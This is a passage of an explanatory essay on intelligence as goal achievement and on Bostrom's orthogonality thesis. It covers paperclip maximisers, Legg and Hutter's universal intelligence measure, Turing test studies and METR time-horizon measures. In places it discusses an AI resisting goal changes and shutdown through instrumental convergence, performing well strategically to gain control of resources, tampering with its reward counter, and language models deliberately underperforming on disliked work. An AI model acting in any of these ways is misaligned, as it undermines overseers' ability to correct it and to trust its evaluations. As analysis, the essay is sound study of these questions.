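# Intelligence as Goal Achievement, and Whether a Superintelligence Could Have Odd Motivations

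## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a machine could be far cleverer than any human and still want nothing except paperclips. Some think it could, because they see cleverness as skill at getting what one wants, which doesn't limit what one might want. Such a machine could plan brilliantly, understand people well, and use all of that ability to make paperclips. Others think that a mind so fixed on paperclips wouldn't deserve to be called "intelligent", or that no such mind could exist. They argue that anything able to outthink people would have richer wants, or would at some point ask itself why it was making paperclips and find no good answer.

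The example goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which imagines a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which resists every attempt to change that goal. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, and it starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Paperclips stand in for any goal that strikes people as pointless.

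This question was hypothetical for years, but it has become practical because AI agents already carry out long tasks for people. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses "agent" to mean, roughly, something that has goals in the world outside it and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best serve those goals. Tarsney also describes how people turn a large language model, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text, into something like an agent. A user states an objective in ordinary words, the model draws up a plan, and the software around the model carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. Someone who hands over a long task this way will not check every step, so it matters a good deal what the system is actually trying to bring about.

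### What a superintelligence is

Bostrom's 2003 paper defines a superintelligence as an intellect that is far better than even the cleverest people at almost everything, and the abilities it lists include social skills, scientific creativity and "general wisdom". Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does not qualify because it was good only at chess, and Bostrom adds that even there it was not vastly better than the best humans. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either. They can do things that no single person could, but they are not unified enough to count as one intellect, and they are very bad at some things, such as holding a live conversation.

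Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a shorter definition, which *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both versions leave open how the intellect works, so it could run on one computer, a network of computers, or cultured brain tissue. The later version also leaves open whether it has conscious experience.

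Neither version specifies what a superintelligence wants. In ordinary speech, being wise partly means caring about the right things, but Bostrom evidently doesn't use "general wisdom" that way, since the same paper includes the paperclip machine. Bostrom also writes that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning, yet he leaves the choice of its original motivations to the designers. Many critics would object here, because much of their disagreement is about whether a mind could excel at moral thinking without any change in what it wants.

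### Goals, and how an agent acts on them

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve something else. For example, a person who packs an umbrella for a walk usually doesn't care about umbrellas. Carrying one is an instrumental goal that serves the goal of staying dry. If the person wants to stay dry only to avoid a miserable afternoon, then staying dry is instrumental too, and the final goal is whatever they want for no further reason.

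The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) notes that humans often seem to value their own survival for its own sake, whereas a machine might value its survival only as a means. Final goals can also change. Bostrom gives the example of a person who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, correctly expecting to come to love the child for its own sake.

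The dispute over paperclips is about final goals. Strange instrumental goals are common and easy to explain. For example, a man who spends his weekends collecting other people's empty bottles may only want the deposit money.

To reason exactly about what an agent will do, theorists write its preferences down as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number saying how strongly the agent prefers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of the umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 60 per cent. The walker gives 10 to ending up dry with free hands, 5 to ending up dry but lugging an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes o, with each weighted by its probability if the agent does A:

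EU(A) = Σ P(o, if A) × U(o)

Taking the umbrella leads to "dry but lugging" whatever the weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

If the three outcomes instead score 8, 4 and 2, the order of preference and the forecast stay the same. But taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so this walker should leave it at home. Two people can agree on the forecast and rank the outcomes the same way but still act differently, because one of them minds the rain less compared with the bother of carrying an umbrella.

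As Tarsney points out, maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, and a function that gives one point per paperclip is as well formed as one that tracks human happiness. Tarsney calls it a substantive assumption that real minds have utility functions, and doubts the standard arguments that a sufficiently optimised agent must behave as if it had one. Bostrom concedes that human beings, with their competing drives, may have no top goal. A utility function is best taken as a way of describing preferences precisely, and we should not expect every capable machine to contain one.

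The walker's calculation also shows that a mind has to do two different things, model the world and choose an action. A world model is whatever in a system represents how things are and what would follow from each action. The walker's includes the 60 per cent forecast and the knowledge that umbrellas keep rain off. Action selection is the choice of one of the available acts, and it uses the utilities.

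AI researchers use "world model" loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds the term applied to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Zhu defines it broadly, as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind define it more narrowly and exactly, as an approximation, with limited error, of the probability that the environment will move from one state to another if the agent takes a given action. Both definitions cover what the walker knows about rain and umbrellas, but not what the walker likes.

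Engineers use the term "policy" for the other half of the job, choosing actions. In Zhu's formal version, a policy takes the task and everything the agent has observed and done so far, and returns a probability for each action the agent might take next. Because the task is a separate input, a single policy can serve many tasks.

In theory, then, knowledge and aims are separate, but the division is less clear in actual systems. Zhu remarks that an action policy may contain an implicit model of the world, and that some recent designs learn to predict and to act through shared representations. The whole disagreement depends on two questions. The first is whether a mind's picture of the world can be separated from its choice of actions outside a worked example about umbrellas. The second is whether capable systems are likely to end up with odd goals.

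### What makes a goal odd

Bostrom's 2012 paper gives three standard examples of artificial minds with odd goals. One wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Another wants to calculate the decimal places of pi indefinitely, and a third wants to maximise the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can ever affect. These examples suggest that an odd goal is a final goal that people would find pointless or alien.

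Oddness is therefore relative to people. It depends on what the agent wants for its own sake, and the outward activity may look ordinary. People compute digits of pi to test hardware, set a record or enjoy themselves, and nobody finds those motives baffling. People would be baffled by a mind that valued the digits and had no further reason. By this standard, an alien might be less odd than a machine. Bostrom expects that an evolved alien would care about things like food, injury and offspring, and says that an artificial mind need not care about any of them even slightly.

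All three of Bostrom's goals are simple, but an odd goal can also be complex. For example, a machine's goal might be to arrange the world's shipping containers according to ten thousand pages of aesthetic rules that no human could see the point of. Odd goals also need not be wicked, and many wicked goals, such as a tyrant's love of power, are easy to understand.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that a few instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means. It is the usual reason for thinking that an odd goal might not be harmless. Self-preservation is the standard example. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and a machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi will both achieve more if they keep running, so each has a reason to resist a shutdown even if neither cares about its own survival.

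### Three questions that people run together

Someone who says that a real superintelligence would never waste its time on paperclips could be making a claim about how to use the word "intelligence", which minds can exist, or what engineers will build. People switch between these claims without noticing, although different considerations apply to each.

The definition of "intelligence" is partly a matter of choice. The paperclip machine would keep making paperclips whether or not we called it intelligent. Similarly, Bostrom points out that a system might fall short of every demanding standard of "rationality" and still be powerful enough to change the world a great deal. The choice of definition still matters, because an argument fails if the meaning of "intelligence" changes partway through.

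The possibility claim is that a superintelligence with an odd goal could exist. It is a claim about what kinds of mind are possible, not about vocabulary. It is modest in one respect, since a single coherent case would establish it, however unlikely anyone was to build such a mind. Bostrom warns in a footnote that although nearly any pairing of goal and intelligence is logically possible, this does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal.

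The likelihood claim is that the superintelligent systems people actually build may well have odd goals. Unlike the possibility claim, it needs evidence about what people are likely to build, which depends on how they train their systems, what they can sell and which mistakes they catch in time. Showing that such systems are possible isn't enough, just as the fact that a town could number its houses in order of the owners' height doesn't make it likely that one will.

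The main positions, with someone who holds each, are these:

- A system is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals across many situations, whatever the goals are: this is the goal-achievement definition, and Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, are its best-known defenders.
- General intelligence, the full human range of abilities, includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them, according to Müller and Cannon.
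- More or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.
- Complex minds are likely to have complex motives, and this may be part of what being intelligent means, as the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argued in a talk, *Superintelligence* (2016), on the site Idle Words.
- A complex system can perfectly well have a simple overarching goal, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI safety, in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*.
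- Paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values, in the view of *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026).
- A machine that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human-like values, as Bostrom believes.
- The leading arguments do not show that people will build systems whose goals depart dramatically from what humans want, or that such systems would seize power, according to the philosopher David Thorstad: Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

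Cegłowski's sentence makes a claim about likelihood and then one about meaning, and a reply to one does not answer the other. Thorstad's argument concerns what agents will actually pursue, so a reader could accept all of it and still agree with Bostrom about which minds are possible.

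## Intelligence defined as success in achieving goals

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, defined intelligence in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He held that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. The word "computational" matters because people also achieve goals through strength or money. A burglar might get into a house by kicking the door down or by working out where the owner hides the spare key, but finding the key takes more intelligence.

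McCarthy didn't think anyone yet had a solid definition of intelligence that avoided a comparison with humans. Legg and Hutter set out to provide one. They collected earlier definitions, more than 70 according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and looked for common features. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they found that people tend to treat intelligence as something an individual has when dealing with its surroundings, connect it with success at some goal, and think it depends on how well the individual adapts when the goals and surroundings change. They combined these features to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They conceded that it is hard to call any one definition objectively correct, though some are clearly more concise, precise and general than others.

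Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards), thinks McCarthy's definition needs no additions. In a debate transcribed by AIhub, Sutton called intelligence "just the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that humans are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives, and he applied the same standard to machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligence could kill everyone, compare intelligence to an engine. A steam engine and an electric motor have few parts in common, but both are engines because of the work they do. In their view, the work of intelligence is predicting and steering the world.

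The best argument for judging intelligence by results is that it works for minds nothing like ours. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of abilities such as learning, memory and planning, without listing which abilities a system must have. If an ability helps, a system that has it will do better, so they don't need to count it separately. A list would also go out of date. Intelligence tests have long included memory and arithmetic problems that are now trivial for a computer, and engineers got a machine to play excellent chess largely by brute-force search.

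Legg and Hutter argue the same way about understanding, creativity and consciousness. Either these affect how well a system performs somewhere, in which case the definition already covers them, or they make no difference to what the system can do. They might still matter enormously for other reasons, such as whether it is wrong to switch the system off. Legg and Hutter could agree, since they don't deny that consciousness exists. Their definition is meant to capture what people need to know about a machine if they plan to use it, compete with it or stop it. For example, someone playing against a chess program needs to know how well it plays, whether or not it really understands chess.

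### Why impressing people is a poor test

The obvious alternative is to judge a machine by whether it seems intelligent to people. The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as the imitation game, comes close to this. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the person. Turing meant the test to be broad, and a judge can bring up almost anything people can discuss in words.

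Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, followed simple rules, such as turning a user's statement back into a question, yet people credited it with human qualities. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, entered ELIZA in the imitation game alongside three language models. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people online, gave each pair of conversations five minutes, and analysed 1,023 games. In some games they gave a model only some useful background and a short instruction to convince the judge that it was human. In others they also told it to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges picked the machine over the human.

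| Machine | Short instruction | Playing a character |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | not tried |
| ELIZA | 23% | does not apply |

A judge who was guessing would pick the machine as the human half the time, so GPT-4.5 in character seemed more human than the humans did. But judges also picked ELIZA about a quarter of the time, roughly as often as GPT-4o. They missed how much more capable GPT-4o was, even though it could write working computer programs and ELIZA could do little more than rearrange what people typed. GPT-4.5 passed as human twice as often when it had a character to play, though the character didn't make it any better at physics or planning.

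The judges' reasons help explain this. They most often mentioned writing style or the flow of the conversation, and seldom knowledge or reasoning. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who noticed that one of the two didn't know something any AI should know. So a machine has to hide some of its abilities to pass. Legg and Hutter made this complaint in 2007, pointing out that a machine does better if it fakes typing errors and pretends to be slow at arithmetic. They also describe a competition in which a judge mistook a human for a machine because the judge thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

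Researchers also disagree about whether the machines really passed, and the outcome depends on the judges and the rules as well as on the machine. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that the earlier studies did not follow Turing's instructions precisely. In their stricter version, only one participant mistook the language model for the human. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed in Finnish. It also describes a test with rock climbers in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about the bodily side of climbing.

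The Turing test is still useful. Jones and Bergen point out that it measures whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, which matters a great deal for fraud. Under the goal-achievement definition, convincing a stranger in a five-minute chat counts as a goal, and GPT-4.5 was good at it, but the definition concerns success across a wide range of goals.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

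To make "a wide range" exact, Legg and Hutter imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. In one of their example games, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If a correct guess earns a reward of 1, guessing one head has an expected reward of 0.5 per round, compared with 0.25 for guessing two.

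An agent's score, which they call its universal intelligence, adds up how well it does in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly its policy for choosing actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given what has happened so far.
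- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string will do.
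- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's overall score.

Environments can't all be given equal weight because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think that intelligent agents rely on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person answers 10. There is also a polynomial that yields 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58, but we would not consider 58 a sensible answer. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents, on average, for choosing the simpler explanation.

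A simple example with three environments shows how the sum works. Their complexities are 1, 2 and 3, so their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist gets full reward in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist gets 0.7 everywhere.

| Agent | K = 1 (weight 0.5) | K = 2 (weight 0.25) | K = 3 (weight 0.125) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
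| Generalist | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6125 |

The specialist scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The generalist scores 0.35 + 0.175 + 0.0875 = 0.6125, which is higher even though the specialist does better in its own environment. If the specialist had been perfect only in the most complex environment, it would have scored 0.125.

Deep Blue, the chess computer, also scores low on Legg and Hutter's measure. It can only play chess, and chess carries little weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked well, takes the best-looking one 90 per cent of the time and acts at random otherwise. The ranking makes more sense if the question is which machine would cope better with a task nobody had prepared it for, though it sounds absurd to anyone who thinks of chess as the height of intellect.

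Nobody can calculate the full score for a real machine, because no procedure will find the shortest program for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the measure is a theoretical definition and not suitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their definition to the mathematical definition of randomness, which also can't be fully checked in practice. If mathematicians had defined "random" as "passes these ten tests", someone could have built an obviously regular sequence that passed all ten. They argue that it is better to define the concept cleanly and then look for good approximations.

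### Which environments should count most

Legg and Hutter's definition is incalculable, but a worse problem is that K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the language the program is written in, or in their terms on the choice of reference machine. Mathematicians usually ignore this because switching languages changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But K appears in an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

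The result in the toy case depends on which language is used to describe the environments. Suppose another language needs 1, 4 and 5 bits to describe the same three environments. The weights become 0.5, 0.0625 and 0.03125, and the generalist's score drops to about 0.416. The specialist still scores 0.5, so it now counts as the more intelligent of the two, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that, with a suitable choice of reference machine, any agent that a computer could run can score as close to the maximum as one likes, even an agent that does the same thing forever. They construct an environment that behaves normally as long as one acts exactly as the chosen agent would, and gives zero reward forever after any departure. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the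 weight. A suitable choice can also push AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the highest possible score on the original measure, as close to the minimum as one likes. Leike and Hutter call the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter show that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. However foolish an agent is, some environment rewards the way it behaves. So this comparison, which needs no weights, cannot rank agents by intelligence.

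Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple. The reference machines in the later proofs are contrived, but nobody has found an agreed way to say which machines are natural, so the formula can't serve as a neutral scale.

The informal definition holds up better because people who compare real systems care about environments that resemble the real world, and very few of those environments punish an agent forever for departing once from a fixed routine. These people still have to specify which tasks count and how much, and two people who weight the tasks differently may rank the same systems differently.

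### Easy goals, luck and resources

A stone whose "goal" is to lie still achieves it perfectly. Legg and Hutter discuss a similar environment, where an agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does. Such an environment adds the same amount to every agent's score. If the toy case had a fourth environment of complexity 4 that always gave a reward of 1, both agents would gain 0.0625 and the generalist would keep the same lead. Easy goals therefore don't make a stone seem intelligent if it is also scored on hard ones.

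A stone also may not have goals at all. In *Rich Sutton*, a page of notes on a 2016 essay by Sutton, Matuschak describes Sutton asking whether a thermostat is trying to achieve anything. Sutton answers with an idea borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a goal when thinking of it that way is useful for understanding what it does. Thinking of a thermostat as having a goal helps a little, but thinking of a stone that way doesn't help at all.

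Luck is another problem for this definition, because unintelligent agents sometimes succeed. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but this time the man pulls out a gun and shoots the player. Someone who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and lived. The formula uses expected reward over many environments, so one lucky escape has little effect on the result. Real tests need repeated trials for the same reason.

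The resources a system uses are harder to set aside. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an unimaginably large table. Most people feel that the machine isn't intelligent, however good its answers are. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care whether a machine uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. If it really can solve a huge range of problems, it has the power that interests them. They add that a rat that solved problems as well as a human would not count as more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

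François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks this definition misses what intelligence is. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines it as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. With enough practice data or built-in knowledge, developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a given task, so skill alone reveals little about its intelligence. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but one needed a hundred practice games and the other ten million. Chollet would call the one that needed fewer games more intelligent, though a test of how well they play now would rate them the same.

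Legg and Hutter's measure captures part of this, since an agent that learns slowly misses out on reward while it is learning. It doesn't adjust for what an agent knew beforehand, which is what Chollet most wants to control for. Which definition is better depends on what one wants to know. Chollet's is more useful for predicting how a system will handle something new, but someone about to play chess against the ten-million-game program needs to know how well it plays. Neither definition includes a test of whether the skill is worth having.

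### Two measures of real achievement

Researchers now try to measure directly how much useful work AI systems can do. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* (2026), the index contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total. Its main measure is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's.

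The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported a score of 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, up from the previous leader's 4.17 per cent. Anthropic released a newer version in November 2026, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, so the best agents can probably complete more of these projects now.

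The index still depends on human judges, who compare every piece of work with the professional's version. They have a much better basis for judgement than Turing's judges did, because they can look at the finished work and the AI gains nothing by sounding human. They could still miss a hidden fault in an attractive piece of work.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, relies on people in another way. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures to find the 50 per cent point. The horizon on METR's original plot doubled about every four months, according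 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and in November 2026 it added much longer and more open-ended ones. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

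When answers can be checked, judging whether a model succeeded doesn't depend on anyone's impression, but the difficulty of a task is still measured by how long it takes people, and that measure is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the human times are also rough estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in them could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis,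 so the trend is more reliable than the individual figures.

Human judges are still used when the work has no checkable answer. Newsroom America describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them, finding none useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Either task would be hard to grade without someone's opinion, so moving away from impressions works best in fields like programming, where a computer can check the result.

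### Whose goals count

In both of these measures, someone other than the AI sets the goal. The same is true of Legg and Hutter's formula, where the reward comes from the environment. They had good reason to set the goal from outside, since an agent with one built-in goal could only show how well it pursues that goal, and a dog or a simple program can't understand a new goal explained in words. So they borrowed the animal trainer's method of rewarding the desired behaviour, and assumed that the agent always tries to get as much reward as possible.

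That assumption fails for a machine that cares only about paperclips. Suppose the generalist in the toy case is such a machine and its reward is a number on a screen. It has no reason to care about the number, so it ignores the tasks and scores 0. If the tester then offers paperclips in proportion to the reward and the machine believes the offer, its score rises to 0.6125, though its abilities haven't changed. It might also have done well without the offer if it expected its owners to put it in charge of a factory for scoring high.

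Legg and Hutter could reply that their agent is just a rule for choosing actions, with no goals of its own, and that a rule which ignores reward is bad at getting reward. That is consistent, but it means that a machine could outwit everyone on Earth in pursuit of paperclips and still get a low score. They acknowledge that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that rewarded the agent based on the state of the world. They put the reward in the environment for simplicity, and because an agent with complete control over its own reward could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs.

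Russell's wording suggests judging a machine by its own objectives instead. The paperclip machine then succeeds by making paperclips, but easy goals become a problem again, since a machine that wants only what it already has would get a perfect score. Yudkowsky has suggested measuring what share of the possible outcomes the agent would have liked at least as much as the one it got, with a smaller share earning a higher score. A machine that fills a continent with paperclips would score well because that outcome would almost never happen otherwise, while a machine that wants only what it already has would score poorly. This method still requires finding out what the machine wants, and Sutton's view that goals depend partly on the observer suggests that the answer won't always be clear.

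The most sensible reading of the definition is that a system is intelligent to the extent that it *could* achieve a wide range of goals if it pursued them. A chess champion who refuses to play hasn't become worse at chess. On this reading, reward is a way to get an agent to show what it can do, and it may fail. A high score over many trials is good evidence of ability, since it is hard to fake a skill one lacks, but a low score is weaker evidence of inability, because the agent may not have been trying. Some language models already do worse at work they have doubts about.

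## What the definition implies about odd goals

If intelligence is only the ability to achieve goals, we can't infer anything about a machine's goals from the fact that it is intelligent. Bostrom developed this idea into an argument in 2012 and called its conclusion the orthogonality thesis. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the orthogonal, or perpendicular, axes of a graph, with a possible mind at more or less every point.

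### Bostrom's argument

The argument has three steps:

1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.
2. A mind can use that skill in the service of any goal.
3. So more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

Bostrom defines intelligence in this narrow, instrumental sense because it is the most useful for predicting what a system will do. The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, though Bostrom argues that it could be true even if Hume was wrong.

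The second step is plausible because planning looks much the same whatever the goal. Someone planning a wedding and someone planning a bank robbery both need to know who will be where, how long the drive takes and what to do if a key person doesn't turn up.

The words "more or less" leave room for exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a complex goal, or enough processing power to connect the goal to its decisions. A mind that can modify itself and strongly wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, adds goals so complicated that the agent would need five planets' worth of material to write them down, or twenty years to check what they were. Armstrong concludes that the thesis is false if taken literally and defends a restricted version, which still covers the goal of making paperclips. In this version, highly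 intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't unmanageably complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

Exceptions like these can make a thesis empty. One commenter on Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Orthogonality Thesis* objects that if "any goal" just means any goal a powerful mind can have, the thesis is true by definition and useless. Armstrong's version mostly avoids this objection, because we can usually tell whether a goal is too complex or refers to intelligence before we know whether a clever mind could hold it.

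Bostrom warns that a machine with a particular goal may be possible without being easy to build. This applies to odd goals as well as humane ones. A team that set out to build a paperclip maximiser might end up with a machine that pursued a different goal.

### What the definition proves by itself

The goal-achievement definition doesn't restrict what the goals may be, so "a superintelligent paperclip maximiser" isn't a contradiction like "a married bachelor", though some people hear it as one. But a description can be free of contradiction and still describe something that can't exist. For example, the definition of "bird" doesn't mention a maximum size, so "a flying bird the size of a bus" isn't a contradiction either, but whether there could be one depends on the physical properties of muscles, bones and air.

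Bostrom's argument has a gap in its second step. A travel agent can plan an excellent fishing holiday without wanting to fish. This shows that planning skill can serve a goal the planner doesn't share, but not that a brilliant mind could have that goal as its own final goal.

Arbital's main example has the same gap. Suppose aliens offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would still eat and do research along the way. The weak form of the article's thesis is that some possible agent makes paperclips without payment because it wants paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent needn't be any more complicated, inefficient or defective than the paid humans.

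The article acknowledges that the strong form would be false if a mind could want paperclips for their own sake only by having a blind spot about how pointless they are, and if that blind spot damaged the rest of its thinking. The paid humans don't need a blind spot, because they have a good reason to make paperclips. So the aliens' offer shows that a mind can plan how to make paperclips, but not whether wanting them for their own sake would damage its thinking.

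Another way to fill the gap is to point out how many possible minds there are. Bostrom remarks that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, but their brains are nearly identical compared with the full range of possible minds. Arbital notes that if it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, so a claim about every mind has an enormous number of chances to be wrong.

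The same reasoning would also imply that a brilliant mind could believe 2 + 2 = 5. We would expect such a mind to be bad at engineering, and a critic can say that wanting paperclips is a similar handicap. Arbital answers that the two cases differ in practice. Bad arithmetic spoils almost any project, whereas a paperclip maximiser has as much reason as anyone to do good science, because science leads to more paperclips. It doesn't need to be curious for its own sake. This argument is much better than the one from the number of minds, but it depends on how thinking works, not on the definition of intelligence.

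### A machine described without the word "intelligence"

People who worry about paperclip maximisers often suggest dropping the word "intelligence" altogether. Imagine a machine that considers each available action, predicts how many paperclips would result, and takes the action with the highest number. In symbols, it picks the action A that maximises

Σ P(o, if A) × N(o)

where N(o) is the number of paperclips in outcome o. This is the umbrella calculation with paperclips in place of the walker's preferences. Suppose the machine can run its factory as usual tomorrow and make 1,000 paperclips, or shut for the day and negotiate for a bigger factory, with a 30 per cent chance of making 5,000 extra paperclips later and a 70 per cent chance of making none. Negotiating has an expected yield of 1,500, so the machine negotiates. The calculation has no step for deciding whether paperclips are worth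 having.

Arbital points out that a paperclip maximiser would be no less powerful if a critic defined "intelligent" in a way that excluded it.

This argument deals with the objection about vocabulary, but it still assumes that someone could build the machine. A real machine couldn't consider every plan, because ten options at each of a hundred steps make 10^100 possible plans, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It would need shortcuts for deciding which plans to consider and which facts to look up. Anyone who thinks that intelligence and motivation are mixed together can argue that they mix in these shortcuts.

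The machine also has to recognise a paperclip. If N is the count from a camera, the machine might get the highest count by placing one paperclip between two mirrors, or by tampering with the counter. According to Arbital, some designs do have this limitation. AIXI-tl, a version of the ideal agent AIXI that a computer could in principle run, can only have goals about its sensory input, such as a reward signal, and it would not be easy to give it a goal about diamonds in the outside world. Building "makes as many paperclips as possible" into a machine is therefore harder than writing it down, but this doesn't refute the possibility claim, which needs only one design that works.

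### Armstrong's argument from what deniers must claim

Armstrong tries to shift the burden of proof by asking what would have to be true if the thesis were false. The argument starts with AIXI, which pursues whatever reward it is given and so can be given any goal that can be measured. AIXI can't be built, but Armstrong imagines a similar being with unlimited resources that designs the best possible machine for achieving some goal G in our world. That machine would be an intelligent agent with goal G, even though its designer is imaginary.

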